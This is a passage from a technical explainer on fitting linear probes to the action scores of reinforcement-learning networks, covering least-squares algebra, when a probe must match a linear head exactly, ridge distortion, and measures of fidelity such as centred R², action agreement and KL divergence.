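# Fitting a linear probe to a network's action scores: what a close match does and does not show

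## What it means to fit a linear probe to a network's action scores

A linear probe is a simple model that researchers fit to the internal activity of a trained neural network. It multiplies each number that one layer outputs by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant to make a prediction. Networks that choose actions, such as those that play games, steer robots or drive cars, usually give each available action a score before picking one, and a researcher can fit a probe to predict those scores. Such a probe takes little compute to fit, and a person can inspect all of its weights. It is harder to determine whether a probe that predicts the scores well also explains how the network decides.

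### A network that scores actions

Networks of this kind mostly learn by reinforcement learning. An agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a reward, and gradually learns to favour actions that lead to more reward. In *Combined Reinforcement Learning via Abstract Representations*, François-Lavet, Bengio and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on Catcher, a simple game in which a ball falls down a screen of 36 by 36 pixels and a paddle at the bottom moves left or right. The agent receives +1 for a catch and −1 for a miss. Three numbers, the paddle's position and the ball's two coordinates, completely describe the state of the game.

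Each layer of a network turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, its activations. In the Catcher agent, an encoder of several layers compresses the 1,296 pixels to just three numbers. Hidden layers of 20, 50 and 20 units follow, and then an output layer with one number for "left" and one for "right". (The full agent also learns to predict what happens next and can plan with those predictions, but the encoder and the scoring layers are enough for an example.)

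The frozen representation is the list of activations at a chosen layer, with the network's weights held fixed, and it stands for the current screen. The native head is everything after that layer, which computes the action scores from the representation. After the last layer of 20 units, the native head is a single linear step, with 20 weights and a constant for each action. A linear probe on those units has the same form, so algebra alone guarantees a perfect match. That guarantee does not hold for a linear probe on the three-number layer, because the native head there still contains three nonlinear hidden layers and the probe is far simpler.

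The action scores in Catcher are Q-values. A Q-value estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes a given action now, with later rewards counting for less. If R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on are the coming rewards and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the return is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

and the true value of action a in state s is the expected return when the agent starts in s, takes a, and from then on follows some fixed rule for choosing actions, called a policy. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) writes this as q(s, a) = E[G | s, a]. Suppose the ball will land on the third move from now, γ is 0.9, and the paddle is so far to the left that only three moves to the right will catch it. Moving right, and playing well afterwards, is worth 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. Moving left makes a miss certain and is worth −0.81, if one counts only this ball. A trained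 network approximates these values. It might output 0.74 for right and −0.69 for left, and it would move right because 0.74 is the larger number.

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues used the same layout for a network that learned seven Atari games from raw pixels. Its last hidden layer had 256 units, and a linear output layer gave one Q-value for each valid action. The games had between 4 and 18 valid actions. The network in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) had 512 units in its last hidden layer, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the 512-unit design.

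Other networks output policy logits. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to reinforcement learning, describes a final linear layer that gives each action a logit, followed by softmax, which turns the logits into probabilities. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Logits of 2 for right and 0 for left give probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 12 and 10, because only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Adding 10 to a Q-value would make it wrong, because a Q-value is an amount of reward.

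### The procedure

The researcher first freezes the network's weights so that training the probe doesn't change the network being measured. The researcher then runs the network on many states and, for each state i, stores the activations hᵢ at the chosen layer and the network's action scores yᵢ.

Next comes the fit. The probe is a matrix of weights W and a list of constants b, and its prediction for state i is Whᵢ + b. Ordinary least squares, or OLS, picks the W and b that make the summed squared error

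Σᵢ ‖Whᵢ + b − yᵢ‖²

as small as possible, with no penalty on the weights. Ridge regression adds a penalty on their squared size. For the 20-unit layer in Catcher, W and b together hold 42 numbers.

The last step is to test the probe on states that were not used to fit it. Fidelity is how closely the probe's outputs match the network's outputs, on stated inputs and by a stated measure. One measure is action agreement, the share of states in which the probe and the network rank the same action first. A probe that outputs 0.50 and −0.90 on the screen above misses both scores by a fair margin but still ranks the same action first as the network does.

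Keeping the test states separate takes care with games, since two frames a moment apart look almost identical. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) fitted each probe on 35,000 frames, tested it on 10,000 others, and made sure the two sets shared no duplicates. A stricter method is to put all the frames from an episode in the same set. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of robot-control models, does this for its OLS probes by dividing the recordings five ways by episode.

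The choice of states also limits the result. Anand and colleagues gathered frames from an agent that acted at random and, separately, from a trained agent that they forced to act at random one time in five. The added randomness produces states that skilled play rarely reaches. In Catcher, for example, a skilled player is rarely across the screen from a ball that is about to land, so fitting and testing a probe only on skilled play gives almost no evidence about those screens.

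### Three things a probe can predict

The conclusions we can draw from a good fit depend on what the yᵢ stand for, even though the least-squares arithmetic is the same in every case.

The probe's targets are the network's own scores, which are 0.74 and −0.69 on the example screen. Fitting the probe tests whether a linear map can reproduce, from this representation, the scores that the native head computes from it. The network provides exact labels for every state, so nobody has to annotate anything. If the network plays badly, a faithful probe reproduces the bad play. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) does something similar with text. It trains linear classifiers to predict how a language model will behave in its output from the model's activations on the input, often with fewer than 1,000 training examples.

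A researcher can instead fit the probe to the true value of each action, 0.81 and −0.81 on the same screen. This tests whether the representation carries information about how good the actions really are. Closeness to the true values is called accuracy, as distinct from closeness to the network's output. Outside toy games the true values are seldom known, so researchers use substitutes. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) fits ridge probes to the frozen representations of robot policies to predict a value-like measure of success, and tests them separately on new demonstrations of familiar tasks and on unfamiliar tasks. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an expert's choice of action in the game Pong, which a linear probe on frozen features predicts with 90.9% accuracy. Policy logits do not estimate a quantity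 outside the network, so they have no true values, and an expert's choice is about the closest substitute.

The target can also be a fact about the state, such as the column of the screen the ball is in. If a given kind of probe can predict the column from the representation, the column is decodable by that kind of probe. For this kind of target, someone has to find the correct values. Anand and colleagues used commented source code for 22 Atari games to find where each game's variables are stored in memory, and labelled 308 of them. The ball's column could be clearly decodable from a Catcher network's representation even if the network scores its actions badly.

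*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) shows how much the correct answer and a model's own answer can differ as probe targets. A language model answered yes on all 1,200 trials of a balanced yes-or-no test, so it was right half the time. A probe on its activations got 89.8% of the same trials right. If the target had been the model's own answer, a probe would have scored 100% just by predicting yes every time, so the score would have been uninformative.

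### Where the method comes from

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the idea to two 2015 papers on training classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words). The name "probe" for a linear classifier on a network's layers comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, and insisted that probing must never influence the network. In ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, their probes' error fell almost continuously from layer to layer, from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest layer they measured. The probes were trained to predict each image's correct class, so these figures measure accuracy rather than how well a probe reproduces ResNet-50's own classifications,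 including its mistakes.

Researchers in reinforcement learning took up probes largely as a way to rate representations. Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to know which ways of pretraining a network on recorded play, without rewards, would later produce good players. Because training full agents to find out is slow and the results vary a lot from run to run, they fitted linear probes to predict whether a reward occurs in a given state and which action an expert takes there. The expert was a separate, fully trained Q-network, so the action probe's target again came from outside the network under study. Across pretraining methods, the reward probe's score correlated with how well agents using the same representations later played nine Atari games, and the probes needed up to 600 times less computation.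 Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) used the same protocol in *On the Importance of Feature Decorrelation for Unsupervised Representation Learning*.

Recent work often adds other tests to the probe. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) probe driving policies for the positions of vehicles one to four seconds ahead. They compare each result with that of a probe on the raw input, then alter the activations to see whether the car's plan changes.

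Most of the evidence about probes, then, concerns facts about the world or the judgment of an outside expert, and it only partly applies to a network's own scores. A Catcher network certainly computes its scores from the same representation that the probe receives, but it may never compute the ball's column.

### Four claims that a close match can suggest

The most modest claim is fidelity, meaning that the probe matches the network's outputs. Comparing the two on states not used to fit the probe can settle this claim for inputs like those tested.

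A close match does not by itself show that the network learned something in training. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) reports that, with enough units, even a network with random weights allows an accurate linear readout of many targets. In the paper's simulation, probes had to recover two hidden variables from a network's activations. Once the network was about 100 units wide, probes did as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. The targets were facts, so the result does not settle the case of action scores, but a researcher needs to compare a high match with one from an untrained network before crediting it to training.

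A close match doesn't show that the network uses what the probe reads. Belinkov considers the lack of any tie between probe and network a main limitation of the method, because a probe can find information that plays no part in the network's own predictions. The problem is subtler with action scores, because they do depend on the representation as a whole. Suppose two of the 20 units in Catcher always carry the same number, and the native head gives weight to only one of them. A probe that puts all of that weight on the other unit matches the scores perfectly on every screen, but changing that unit by hand doesn't change the network's scores. Changing an activation directly and watching the output is an intervention, which *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) treats as an important check on any probe. A probe direction is intervention-faithful when moving the activation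 along it changes the network's output as the probe predicts.

A close match is not enough to support the most ambitious claim, that the probe shows how the network computes its scores. That would require describing the steps from input to score in enough detail to predict what happens when one of them changes. A linear probe is a single weighted sum and does not describe the layers that produced its inputs. For example, two Catcher networks could give identical scores on every screen even if one first computes the distance between ball and paddle and the other responds separately to each arrangement it encountered in training. A probe on the last hidden layer could match both networks equally well.

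## How the least-squares fit works and when a perfect match is guaranteed

A computer can find the exact solution to ordinary least squares directly, without the gradual training that produced the network. The algebra behind that solution also shows when a probe must match the network perfectly. The main case is a probe on the last hidden layer of an ordinary Q-network.

### The solution

Stack the stored activations into a matrix H with one row per state. Each row holds the activations in that state followed by a 1, so that the probe's constants can join its other weights. The score matrix S has one row per state and one column per action. The unknown matrix B has one column per action, which holds that action's weights with its constant at the bottom. The probe's predictions for all the states are then HB, and the sum of squared errors that OLS minimises is

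‖HB − S‖².

At the minimum, the derivative of this sum with respect to each entry of B is zero. That condition gives the normal equations,

HᵀH B = HᵀS,

where Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns swapped. If no column of H is a weighted sum of the others, HᵀH has an inverse and there is exactly one solution:

B = (HᵀH)⁻¹HᵀS.

The normal equations also have a geometric meaning, which is easier to see in the form Hᵀ(S − HB) = 0. With N states, one action's scores are a point in N-dimensional space. The predictions a linear probe can make for that action form a subspace, the set of all weighted sums of H's columns. The equations require the errors, S − HB, to be perpendicular to this subspace, so the OLS predictions are the perpendicular projection of the network's scores onto it. If the scores already lie in the subspace, the predictions equal the scores and the error is zero.

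Each action's weights depend only on that action's scores, because the total error is a sum over actions and the weights for "right" appear only in the terms for "right". The lecture notes *10.4 Multioutput Linear Model* explain that fitting several outputs together gives the same weights as fitting them one at a time. The least-squares routine in NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, solves for each column of S separately.

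### A worked example

Take a network with two activations at the probed layer, h₁ and h₂, and a native head that computes

left = −0.2h₁ + 0.6h₂ + 0.2

right = 0.5h₁ − 0.3h₂ + 0.1

The researcher ignores these formulas and records only the activations and scores in four states.

| State | h₁ | h₂ | Score for left | Score for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
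| C | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

For "right", with unknown weights w₁ and w₂ and constant b, the normal equations are

2w₁ + w₂ + 2b = 0.9

w₁ + 2w₂ + 2b = 0.1

2w₁ + 2w₂ + 4b = 0.8

The 0.9 is the sum of the scores for "right" in the states where h₁ is 1, the 0.1 is the same sum for h₂, and the 0.8 is the sum over all four states. Halving the last equation gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b = 0.4. Subtracting that from each of the other two gives w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.3, so b = 0.1. The same steps with the scores for "left" give w₁ = −0.2, w₂ = 0.6 and b = 0.2. These are the native head's weights, which OLS has recovered from the recorded numbers alone.

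Suppose the head ends with a rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This changes only one of the eight scores, "right" in state C, from −0.2 to 0. The solution for "right" becomes w₁ = 0.4, w₂ = −0.2 and b = 0.15, and the probe predicts 0.15, 0.55, −0.05 and 0.35 where the network outputs 0.1, 0.6, 0 and 0.3. Although this nonlinear step changed the score in only one state, all three fitted numbers are different and the probe is off by 0.05 in every state. No other linear probe has a smaller squared error on these states. The weights for "left" stay the same, and its match is still perfect.

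### Why a linear head guarantees the match

If the native head is linear in the probed layer, its weights and constants form a matrix B* with the same layout as B, and S = HB* holds exactly. This means B* gives zero error, and since OLS minimizes the error, the OLS fit must also have zero error.

This argument holds regardless of what the network has learned. The probe would perfectly match the action scores of an untrained network, a network that loses every game, or a network whose last-layer weights had been replaced with random numbers.

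Recovering the weights takes a further condition. Substituting HB* for S in the OLS solution gives

B = (HᵀH)⁻¹HᵀHB* = B*,

but only if the inverse exists. There must be at least as many states as columns in H, and no column may be redundant. The last hidden layer of the Catcher network has 20 units, so H has 21 columns and 21 suitable states would be enough. For a Q-network with 512 units and 18 actions, 513 suitable states would determine all 9,234 weights and constants. Researchers usually collect more. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, used 8,000 prompts to fit probes to 4,096 activations of the language model Llama-2-7B, which made the OLS solution unique. With fewer states than columns, OLS can usually fit any targets at all, so a perfect fit to those states is uninformative.

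When B equals B*, the probe and the native head are the same function, so they match on every state, including states quite unlike those used in the fit.

A perfect match of this kind is a good check on the code. If the errors are larger than rounding can explain, there is a mistake somewhere. The researcher may have saved the activations from before the rectifier instead of after it, paired each screen with the next screen's scores, or loaded two different versions of the network. A perfect match is reassuring, but it isn't a discovery about the network, because anyone with access to the network could have copied the same weights from its last layer.

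### Redundant and inactive features

A redundant feature, like the duplicate units in Catcher, doesn't prevent a perfect fit, but infinitely many sets of weights achieve it. Suppose a third unit in the worked example copies h₁ and the native head gives it zero weight. The head's weights for "right" on h₁ and its copy are then 0.5 and 0, but 0 and 0.5 or 10 and −9.5 would give the same scores. In general, if Hn = 0 for some nonzero list of weights n, adding any multiple of n to an action's weights leaves all its predictions on the data unchanged.

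Of these solutions, NumPy returns the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which here puts 0.25 on each of the two units. The native head uses different weights, and NumPy's solution also depends on the scale of each unit. If the copy carried ten times h₁, the smallest solution would put about 0.005 on h₁ and 0.05 on the copy, so the copy would supply 99% of their joint contribution to the score. Harris (2018), in *lstsq underdetermined behaviour*, a discussion on NumPy's mailing list, calls the smallest solution "pretty useless" in practice because there is generally no natural way to choose the scales.

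Inactive units cause a similar problem. A rectified unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If it outputs zero in every recorded state, the data contain no evidence about its weight, and NumPy sets that weight to zero. If the native head's weight on that unit is 2 and the unit outputs 0.3 on some new screen, the probe's score is off by 0.6. With redundant or inactive features, the guarantee covers the states used in the fit and extends to new states only if the same redundancy holds there.

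This happens in real networks. *Shallow Updates for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Mankowitz and colleagues, 2017) reports that 96% of the features in a deep Q-network's last hidden layer were zero by the end of training on the Atari game Breakout. The paper gives this sparseness as one possible reason its unregularised least-squares fits were unstable. When a feature is almost redundant, OLS has a unique solution in exact arithmetic, but small rounding errors can change the weights a great deal. NumPy therefore ignores any direction in which the data vary by less than a tiny fraction of the largest variation.

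### Heads and layers without the guarantee

A perfect match is guaranteed only if every step between the probed layer and the scores is linear, so the guarantee doesn't hold for the Catcher network's three-number layer. A head with rectifiers can still behave linearly on a limited set of states if none of its units switches on or off among them, and the match on those states is then perfect.

Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a layer's activations in the current state and divides by their spread. Doubling every activation leaves the normalised numbers, and so the scores, essentially unchanged, but it doubles a linear probe's weighted sum. A perfect match is therefore guaranteed for a probe on the normalised activations, but not for one on the activations before this step. Batch normalisation, by contrast, normally applies the same shift and scale to every state in a frozen network.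 That is a linear operation, so a probe placed before it can match perfectly, with weights that combine the scaling and the head.

A layer after the scores can have the same effect. In *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026) add a fixed final layer that adds k times the average of its inputs to each input, where k is a constant. With k = 2, inputs of 3 and 1 become Q-values of 7 and 5. The step is linear, so a probe on the last hidden layer still matches perfectly, but its weights combine the stored output weights with the effect of the added layer. Because the layer is invertible, a researcher who knows k can recover the stored weights.

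In a dueling network, the result depends on which units the probe receives. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, split a Q-network into two streams after its shared image-processing layers. One stream outputs a single number V for the state, and the other outputs an advantage A for each action. The network combines them as

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − (average of A(s, ·) over all actions).

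Each stream has a hidden layer of 512 rectified units. The scores are linear in these two layers combined, so a probe on all 1,024 units matches them perfectly. They are not linear in the shared layer, because the rectified units come between it and the scores. A probe on the advantage stream's 512 units alone is guaranteed to recover the advantages minus their average, but not the Q-values, which also include V. This is still enough to rank the actions, because V is the same for all of them.

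Even the probe on all 1,024 units cannot recover the stored advantage weights. Adding the same list of numbers to every action's advantage weights changes all the advantages by the same amount, and subtracting the mean advantage cancels that change. OLS instead returns each action's advantage weights minus the average weights across actions. Wang and colleagues included the subtraction to remove a similar ambiguity. Without it, adding a constant to V and subtracting the same constant from every advantage would leave the Q-values unchanged.

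At an earlier layer, how well a linear probe fits has to be tested. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a Q-network with three convolutional layers, which process the image, followed by four fully connected ones. The researchers froze the layers up to and including the first fully connected one and trained a single new linear layer on top. A linear layer attached directly to the convolutional layers was not "sufficient to learn anything". The new layers were trained on the task rather than to copy the old scores, so this is evidence about accuracy and only suggestive about fidelity.

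A perfect match is also not guaranteed when the activations come from one network and the scores from another, even if both networks play the same game well. The probe may still fit closely because, as Kutluozen and colleagues point out, enough features of almost any kind can fit a smooth target.

### Policy logits

When the scores are policy logits, adding the same constant c to every action's score in a state leaves the policy unchanged, because it multiplies every term in the softmax by eᶜ and the factor cancels. The constant can differ from state to state. A probe that overestimates every logit by 3 in one state and underestimates every logit by 5 in the next therefore reproduces the policy exactly in both, although the squared error that OLS minimizes is large.

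Different weights can describe the same policy. Adding the same list of weights u to every action's weights adds the same number, u·h, to every logit in a given state, which leaves the policy unchanged. If the head is linear and has no redundant features, OLS still returns the network's own weights, because it fits the logits, not the policy.

A researcher who cares only about the policy can subtract the average logit in each state before fitting. If C is the matrix that performs this subtraction, the solution becomes (HᵀH)⁻¹HᵀSC = BC, so fitting first and then subtracting from the weights their average across actions gives the same result.

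The subtraction matters most when the researcher has saved log-probabilities instead of logits. The log-probability of an action is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax total, and that logarithm is not linear in the activations. Suppose the logit for "right" equals a single activation h and the logit for "left" is always 0. As h goes from 0 to 2 to 4, the log-probability of "right" goes from −0.69 to −0.13 to −0.02, which is not a straight line. A linear probe can't match it exactly, even though the head that produces the logits is linear. Subtracting the average over actions in each state removes the logarithm, since it is the same for every action, so the probe can match the scores perfectly again.

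### Why ridge regression distorts an exactly linear head

With λ as the strength of the penalty, *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the ridge solution, which in the notation here is

B = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹HᵀS,

where I is the identity matrix. If the head is linear and S = HB*, the extra λI stops HᵀH from cancelling, so the result is no longer B*.

The distortion is easiest to calculate along the principal directions of the activations, where the activations' components are uncorrelated with one another. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) shows that ridge multiplies the OLS prediction's component in each of these directions by d²/(d² + λ), where d² is the activations' sum of squared deviations along that direction. In the worked example, h₁ and h₂ are uncorrelated and each has d² = 1, so with λ = 1 and no penalty on the constant, ridge halves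 every weight. The weights for "right" shrink from 0.5 and −0.3 to 0.25 and −0.15, and the predicted scores move towards their average.

The distortion is worse when h₁ and h₂ vary by different amounts. Suppose h₂ ran from 0 to 0.1 instead of 0 to 1 and the native head's weights on it were ten times larger, so that every score stayed the same. A perfect linear match would still exist, and OLS would recover the larger weights. Ridge with λ = 1 would still halve the weights on h₁ but would cut those on h₂ to about 1% of their true size. In state B, the ridge probe would then output 0.35 for left and 0.33 for right, while the network outputs 0 and 0.6, so the probe would rank the wrong action first.

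People normally use ridge because, as *Mathematics of Data Science* explains, a small bias in the weights can make them much less sensitive to noise. An exactly linear head adds only rounding noise to its scores, so the bias has almost no benefit. Emneby and colleagues recommend ridge for probes that predict a fact about the world imperfectly, where OLS can put large weights on directions the network does not use.

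*Double Descent* (2024) shows that ridge approaches the OLS solution with the smallest weights as λ approaches zero. Its weights are therefore also arbitrary when features are redundant. According to *Ridge Regularization* (2020), ridge gives exact copies of a feature equal weights, whichever copy the native head uses.

### Refitting the last layer of a deep Q-network

In 2017, Levine and colleagues also used the linear last layer to train better players, with a method called the least-squares deep Q-network, or LS-DQN. The network trains in the usual way for 500,000 steps, then a least-squares fit replaces the weights of its last layer, and this cycle is repeated 100 times. Each fit uses up to a million records of past play, which the agent already stores for its ordinary training.

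The targets differ from those of a probe fitted to the network's own scores. In the simpler of the two versions they tested, the target for an action the agent took is

y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward that followed, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is the network's best score there. Suppose a Catcher network gives 0.74 for moving right, the move earns no immediate reward, and the best score on the next screen is 0.85. With γ = 0.9 the target is 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, so the fit tries to raise the score. A probe's target would be 0.74, and refitting the last layer to that would leave it as it was. Each record also covers only the action the agent took, so LS-DQN fits each action's weights to fewer states than a probe, which has a score for every action in every state.

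Fits without regularisation gave poor results. An ordinary ridge penalty helped, but a penalty that pulls the weights towards the network's current weights w₀ worked better across games:

w = (A + λI)⁻¹(c + λw₀).

Here A is the average over the records of each feature vector times its own transpose, and c is the average of each feature vector times its target. If the targets were the network's own scores, c would equal Aw₀ and the formula would return exactly w₀ for any positive λ, so this penalty avoids the distortion that ridge causes in a linear head.

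LS-DQN with these targets beat the published scores of the standard deep Q-network on all five Atari games tested. The best average score rose from 401 to 439 in Breakout and from 1,976 to 3,361 in Space Invaders. Adding the refits to Double DQN, an improved training method, raised scores in four games and lowered the score in Q*bert. In further experiments on Breakout, much of the benefit appeared to come from fitting a large batch of data at once instead of the small batches used in ordinary training. The refits in those experiments changed the weights by only about 0.03% of their original size.

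Komatsu (2025), in *Application of linear regression and quasi-Newton methods to the deep reinforcement learning*, later adapted the method to continuous actions, such as the forces a simulated robot applies to its joints. Komatsu refitted the last layers of both the network that chooses actions and the network that scores them. In the first, ordinary ridge made the output weights too small, so Komatsu used a penalty centred on the current weights, as Levine and colleagues had. *Fourier Neural Operators with Least-Squares Readout Refit for Learning Random Obstacle-to-Solution Maps* (2026) applies the same kind of refit to networks that approximate the solutions of mathematical problems. This fit also uses the task's targets, and it helps little when ordinary training has already brought the last layer close to the least-squares optimum.

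## How to measure the match between probe and network

When the native head is linear in the probed layer, an OLS probe reproduces every score up to rounding, and any sensible measure will show the match. Otherwise, the probe makes errors, and the same errors can look trivial by one measure and serious by another.

In the formulas below, yᵢₐ is the network's score for action a in state i, and ŷᵢₐ is the probe's. There are K actions and N test states, and the researcher did not use the test states to fit the probe.

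### Errors in the scores

The mean squared error is the quantity that OLS minimises, averaged over the test states and actions:

MSE = (1/NK) Σᵢ Σₐ (ŷᵢₐ − yᵢₐ)²

The square root of the mean squared error (MSE) is a typical error in the units of the scores. The MSE means little on its own, because an error of 0.5 is harmless if the best action leads the others by 20 but serious if it leads by 0.1.

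R² compares the errors with the spread of the scores. For one action it is

R²ₐ = 1 − Σᵢ (yᵢₐ − ŷᵢₐ)² / Σᵢ (yᵢₐ − ȳₐ)²,

where ȳₐ is the network's average score for that action. A perfect match gives 1. A probe that outputs the average in every state gets 0, and a worse probe gets a negative number.

Pooled R² is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's mean squared error, summed over all actions, to the variance of the scores, summed the same way. The actions whose scores vary most therefore dominate the result. For example, if the scores for "right" have a variance of 100, those for "fire" have a variance of 1, and the probe's mean squared error is 1 for both, then R² is 0.99 for "right" and 0 for "fire", but the pooled R² is 0.98.

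R² also depends on the test states. A probe with a typical error of 1 has an R² of 0.99 on states whose scores have a standard deviation of 10, but only 0.75 on states where the standard deviation is 2.

### A high R² with choices at chance

Take a network with two actions. The value of the state, V, varies from state to state with a standard deviation of 10. One action scores V + 0.5 and the other V − 0.5, and which of them gets the higher score is random. Each action's scores then have a variance of 10² + 0.5² = 100.25. A probe that returns V for both actions is off by 0.5 every time, so

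R² = 1 − 0.25/100.25 ≈ 0.9975.

This probe gives the two actions equal scores in every state. Whatever rule breaks the tie, it picks the network's action half the time.

A probe that keeps the +0.5 or −0.5 but replaces V with its overall average has an R² of about 0.0025, and it picks the network's action every time.

The remedy is to subtract each state's mean score before computing R², for the network and the probe separately:

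y′ᵢₐ = yᵢₐ − (average of yᵢ over all actions)

In the example, the network's centred scores are +0.5 and −0.5. The probe that returns V has centred scores of 0, so its R² falls from 0.9975 to 0. The other probe's R² rises to 1.

Centring works because an error shared by all the actions in a state can't change their order. If eₐ is the probe's error on action a and ē is the average error in that state, the mean squared error in the state splits exactly into two parts:

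(1/K) Σₐ eₐ² = ē² + (1/K) Σₐ (eₐ − ē)²

Only the last term can affect the choice of action. In the earlier Catcher example, the network's scores were 0.74 and −0.69 and the probe's were 0.50 and −0.90. The probe's errors of −0.24 and −0.21 are nearly equal, so more than 99% of the squared error is shared. The probe's score gap in favor of "right" is 1.40, close to the network's 1.43.

Real networks can have a similar imbalance between state values and action differences. Wang and colleagues report that after training with Double DQN on the Atari game Seaquest, the average state value was about 15, while the average gap between the best and second-best actions was about 0.04. An error of 0.3% of the average value on one of those two actions is enough to swap them. These averages don't determine R², which depends on how much the values vary between states, but they show how small the differences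 behind a choice can be. Nagarajan and colleagues divide this gap by the absolute value of the average Q-value to get a relative action gap. The extra layer they added to the network increased the relative gap in a large majority of 57 Atari games, so the imbalance depends on the network's design as well as on the game.

*Policy Distillation* (2015) describes experiments that trained new networks to copy deep Q-networks with the same architecture on four Atari games. Copies trained on squared error performed worse than copies trained to match the original's choices or action probabilities, even though training reduced the squared error. The paper's explanation is that the best action's Q-value is often only very slightly higher than the others, and such small differences have little effect on the squared error.

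Centred R² can also be misleading. If 17 of 18 actions are almost equally good and one is disastrous, the disastrous action can account for most of the centred variation. A probe that predicts only how bad that action is will then have a high centred R² but choose among the other 17 more or less at random.

### Agreement, margins and ranks

Action agreement measures the choice directly:

agreement = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[the action with the highest ŷᵢₐ is the action with the highest yᵢₐ]

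Agreement scores 1 when the probe and the network rank the same action highest, and 0 otherwise. An error that shifts every action's score equally doesn't affect agreement, and the probe that returns V gets 50%. But agreement counts a mismatch between nearly tied actions the same as a serious mistake, and it ignores every action below the top one. It can also be high for a trivial reason, for example because the network takes the same action in almost every state, so it needs a baseline.

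The margin, the network's best score minus its second best, provides much of the missing information. If the probe's error on every action is less than half the margin, the probe must choose the same action as the network, because the best action's score falls by less than half the margin and every other score rises by less than half. A disagreement at a margin of 5 therefore means that at least one score is wrong by 2.5 or more, while a disagreement at a margin of 0.01 may come from negligible errors of about 0.005.

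Researchers should report agreement separately for small, medium and large margins, along with the share of states in each group. An overall agreement of 90% could come from a probe that errs only in near-ties or from one that fails in the 10% of states where the choice matters most.

Rank correlation takes all the actions into account. Spearman's version, for one state without ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σₐ dₐ² / (K(K² − 1)),

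where dₐ is the difference between action a's rank in the network's scores and its rank in the probe's. The researcher then averages ρ over states. It ignores the size of the gaps and gives no special weight to the top of the list. With 18 actions, swapping the best two gives a ρ of 0.998, and so does swapping the worst two, although only the first swap changes what the agent does. With two actions ρ is always 1 or −1, so it adds nothing to agreement. Computing one correlation over all states together, instead of one per state, would bring back the problem with V.

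### Differences between policies

If the scores are policy logits, the natural comparison is between the two sets of action probabilities. With p for the network's probabilities in a state and q for the probe's, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σₐ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)).

The KL divergence, KL(network ‖ probe), is zero when the two sets of action probabilities are identical. It grows without limit as the probe's probability for an action the network might take approaches zero. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change it. An average over states can hide a few large failures, and a small divergence doesn't guarantee that the probe and network have the same top action when two actions are nearly tied.

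*Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) explains that KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) have the same minimum if the copy can match the original exactly, but not if it is too simple to do so. In that case, minimising KL(p‖q) pushes the copy to spread its probability over everything the original might do, while minimising KL(q‖p) lets it concentrate its probability on one of the original's options.

Q-values are not logits, so a researcher has to convert them into probabilities before computing a KL divergence, usually by dividing them by a temperature τ and applying softmax. *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025) does this to train small copies of a network that controls radio links, and notes that a low temperature sharpens the differences between actions. The temperature can greatly change the result. For the probe that returns V, the divergence in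 every state is 0.001 at τ = 10, 0.11 at τ = 1 and 0.69 at τ = 0.1, using natural logarithms. A KL divergence between Q-networks therefore can't be interpreted unless the report gives the temperature.

### What a wrong choice costs

With Q-values, the network's own scores put a price on each disagreement. The score lost in state i is

Lᵢ = (network's highest score) − (network's score for the probe's action).

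The reward lost by taking the probe's preferred action instead of the network's can be estimated as the difference between the network's scores for the two actions. The loss is zero when the probe and network prefer the same action. The probe that returns V loses 1 in half the states, an average of 0.5. In Seaquest, taking the second-best action would lose about 0.04 on average. This measure assumes that the network's estimates are right and that the network takes over again after the probe's one action. Policy logits aren't amounts of reward, so a difference between them can't be read as lost reward.

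The most direct way to measure the full consequences of the probe's mistakes is to let it act in the network's place for whole episodes and compare the average returns. However, this measures performance more than fidelity, because a probe can get the same return with a different strategy, or a higher return by avoiding the network's mistakes.

If the network's Q-values are the true values of its own play, the expected return lost by letting the probe choose actions equals the discounted sum of the scores lost at each step. This sum runs over the states the probe reaches, but researchers normally measure score lost on states the network reaches.

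Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, adapt a bound that uses only the network's states. For rewards of at most 1, it is

(copy's return) − (network's return) ≥ A − γD² / (2(1 − γ)³).

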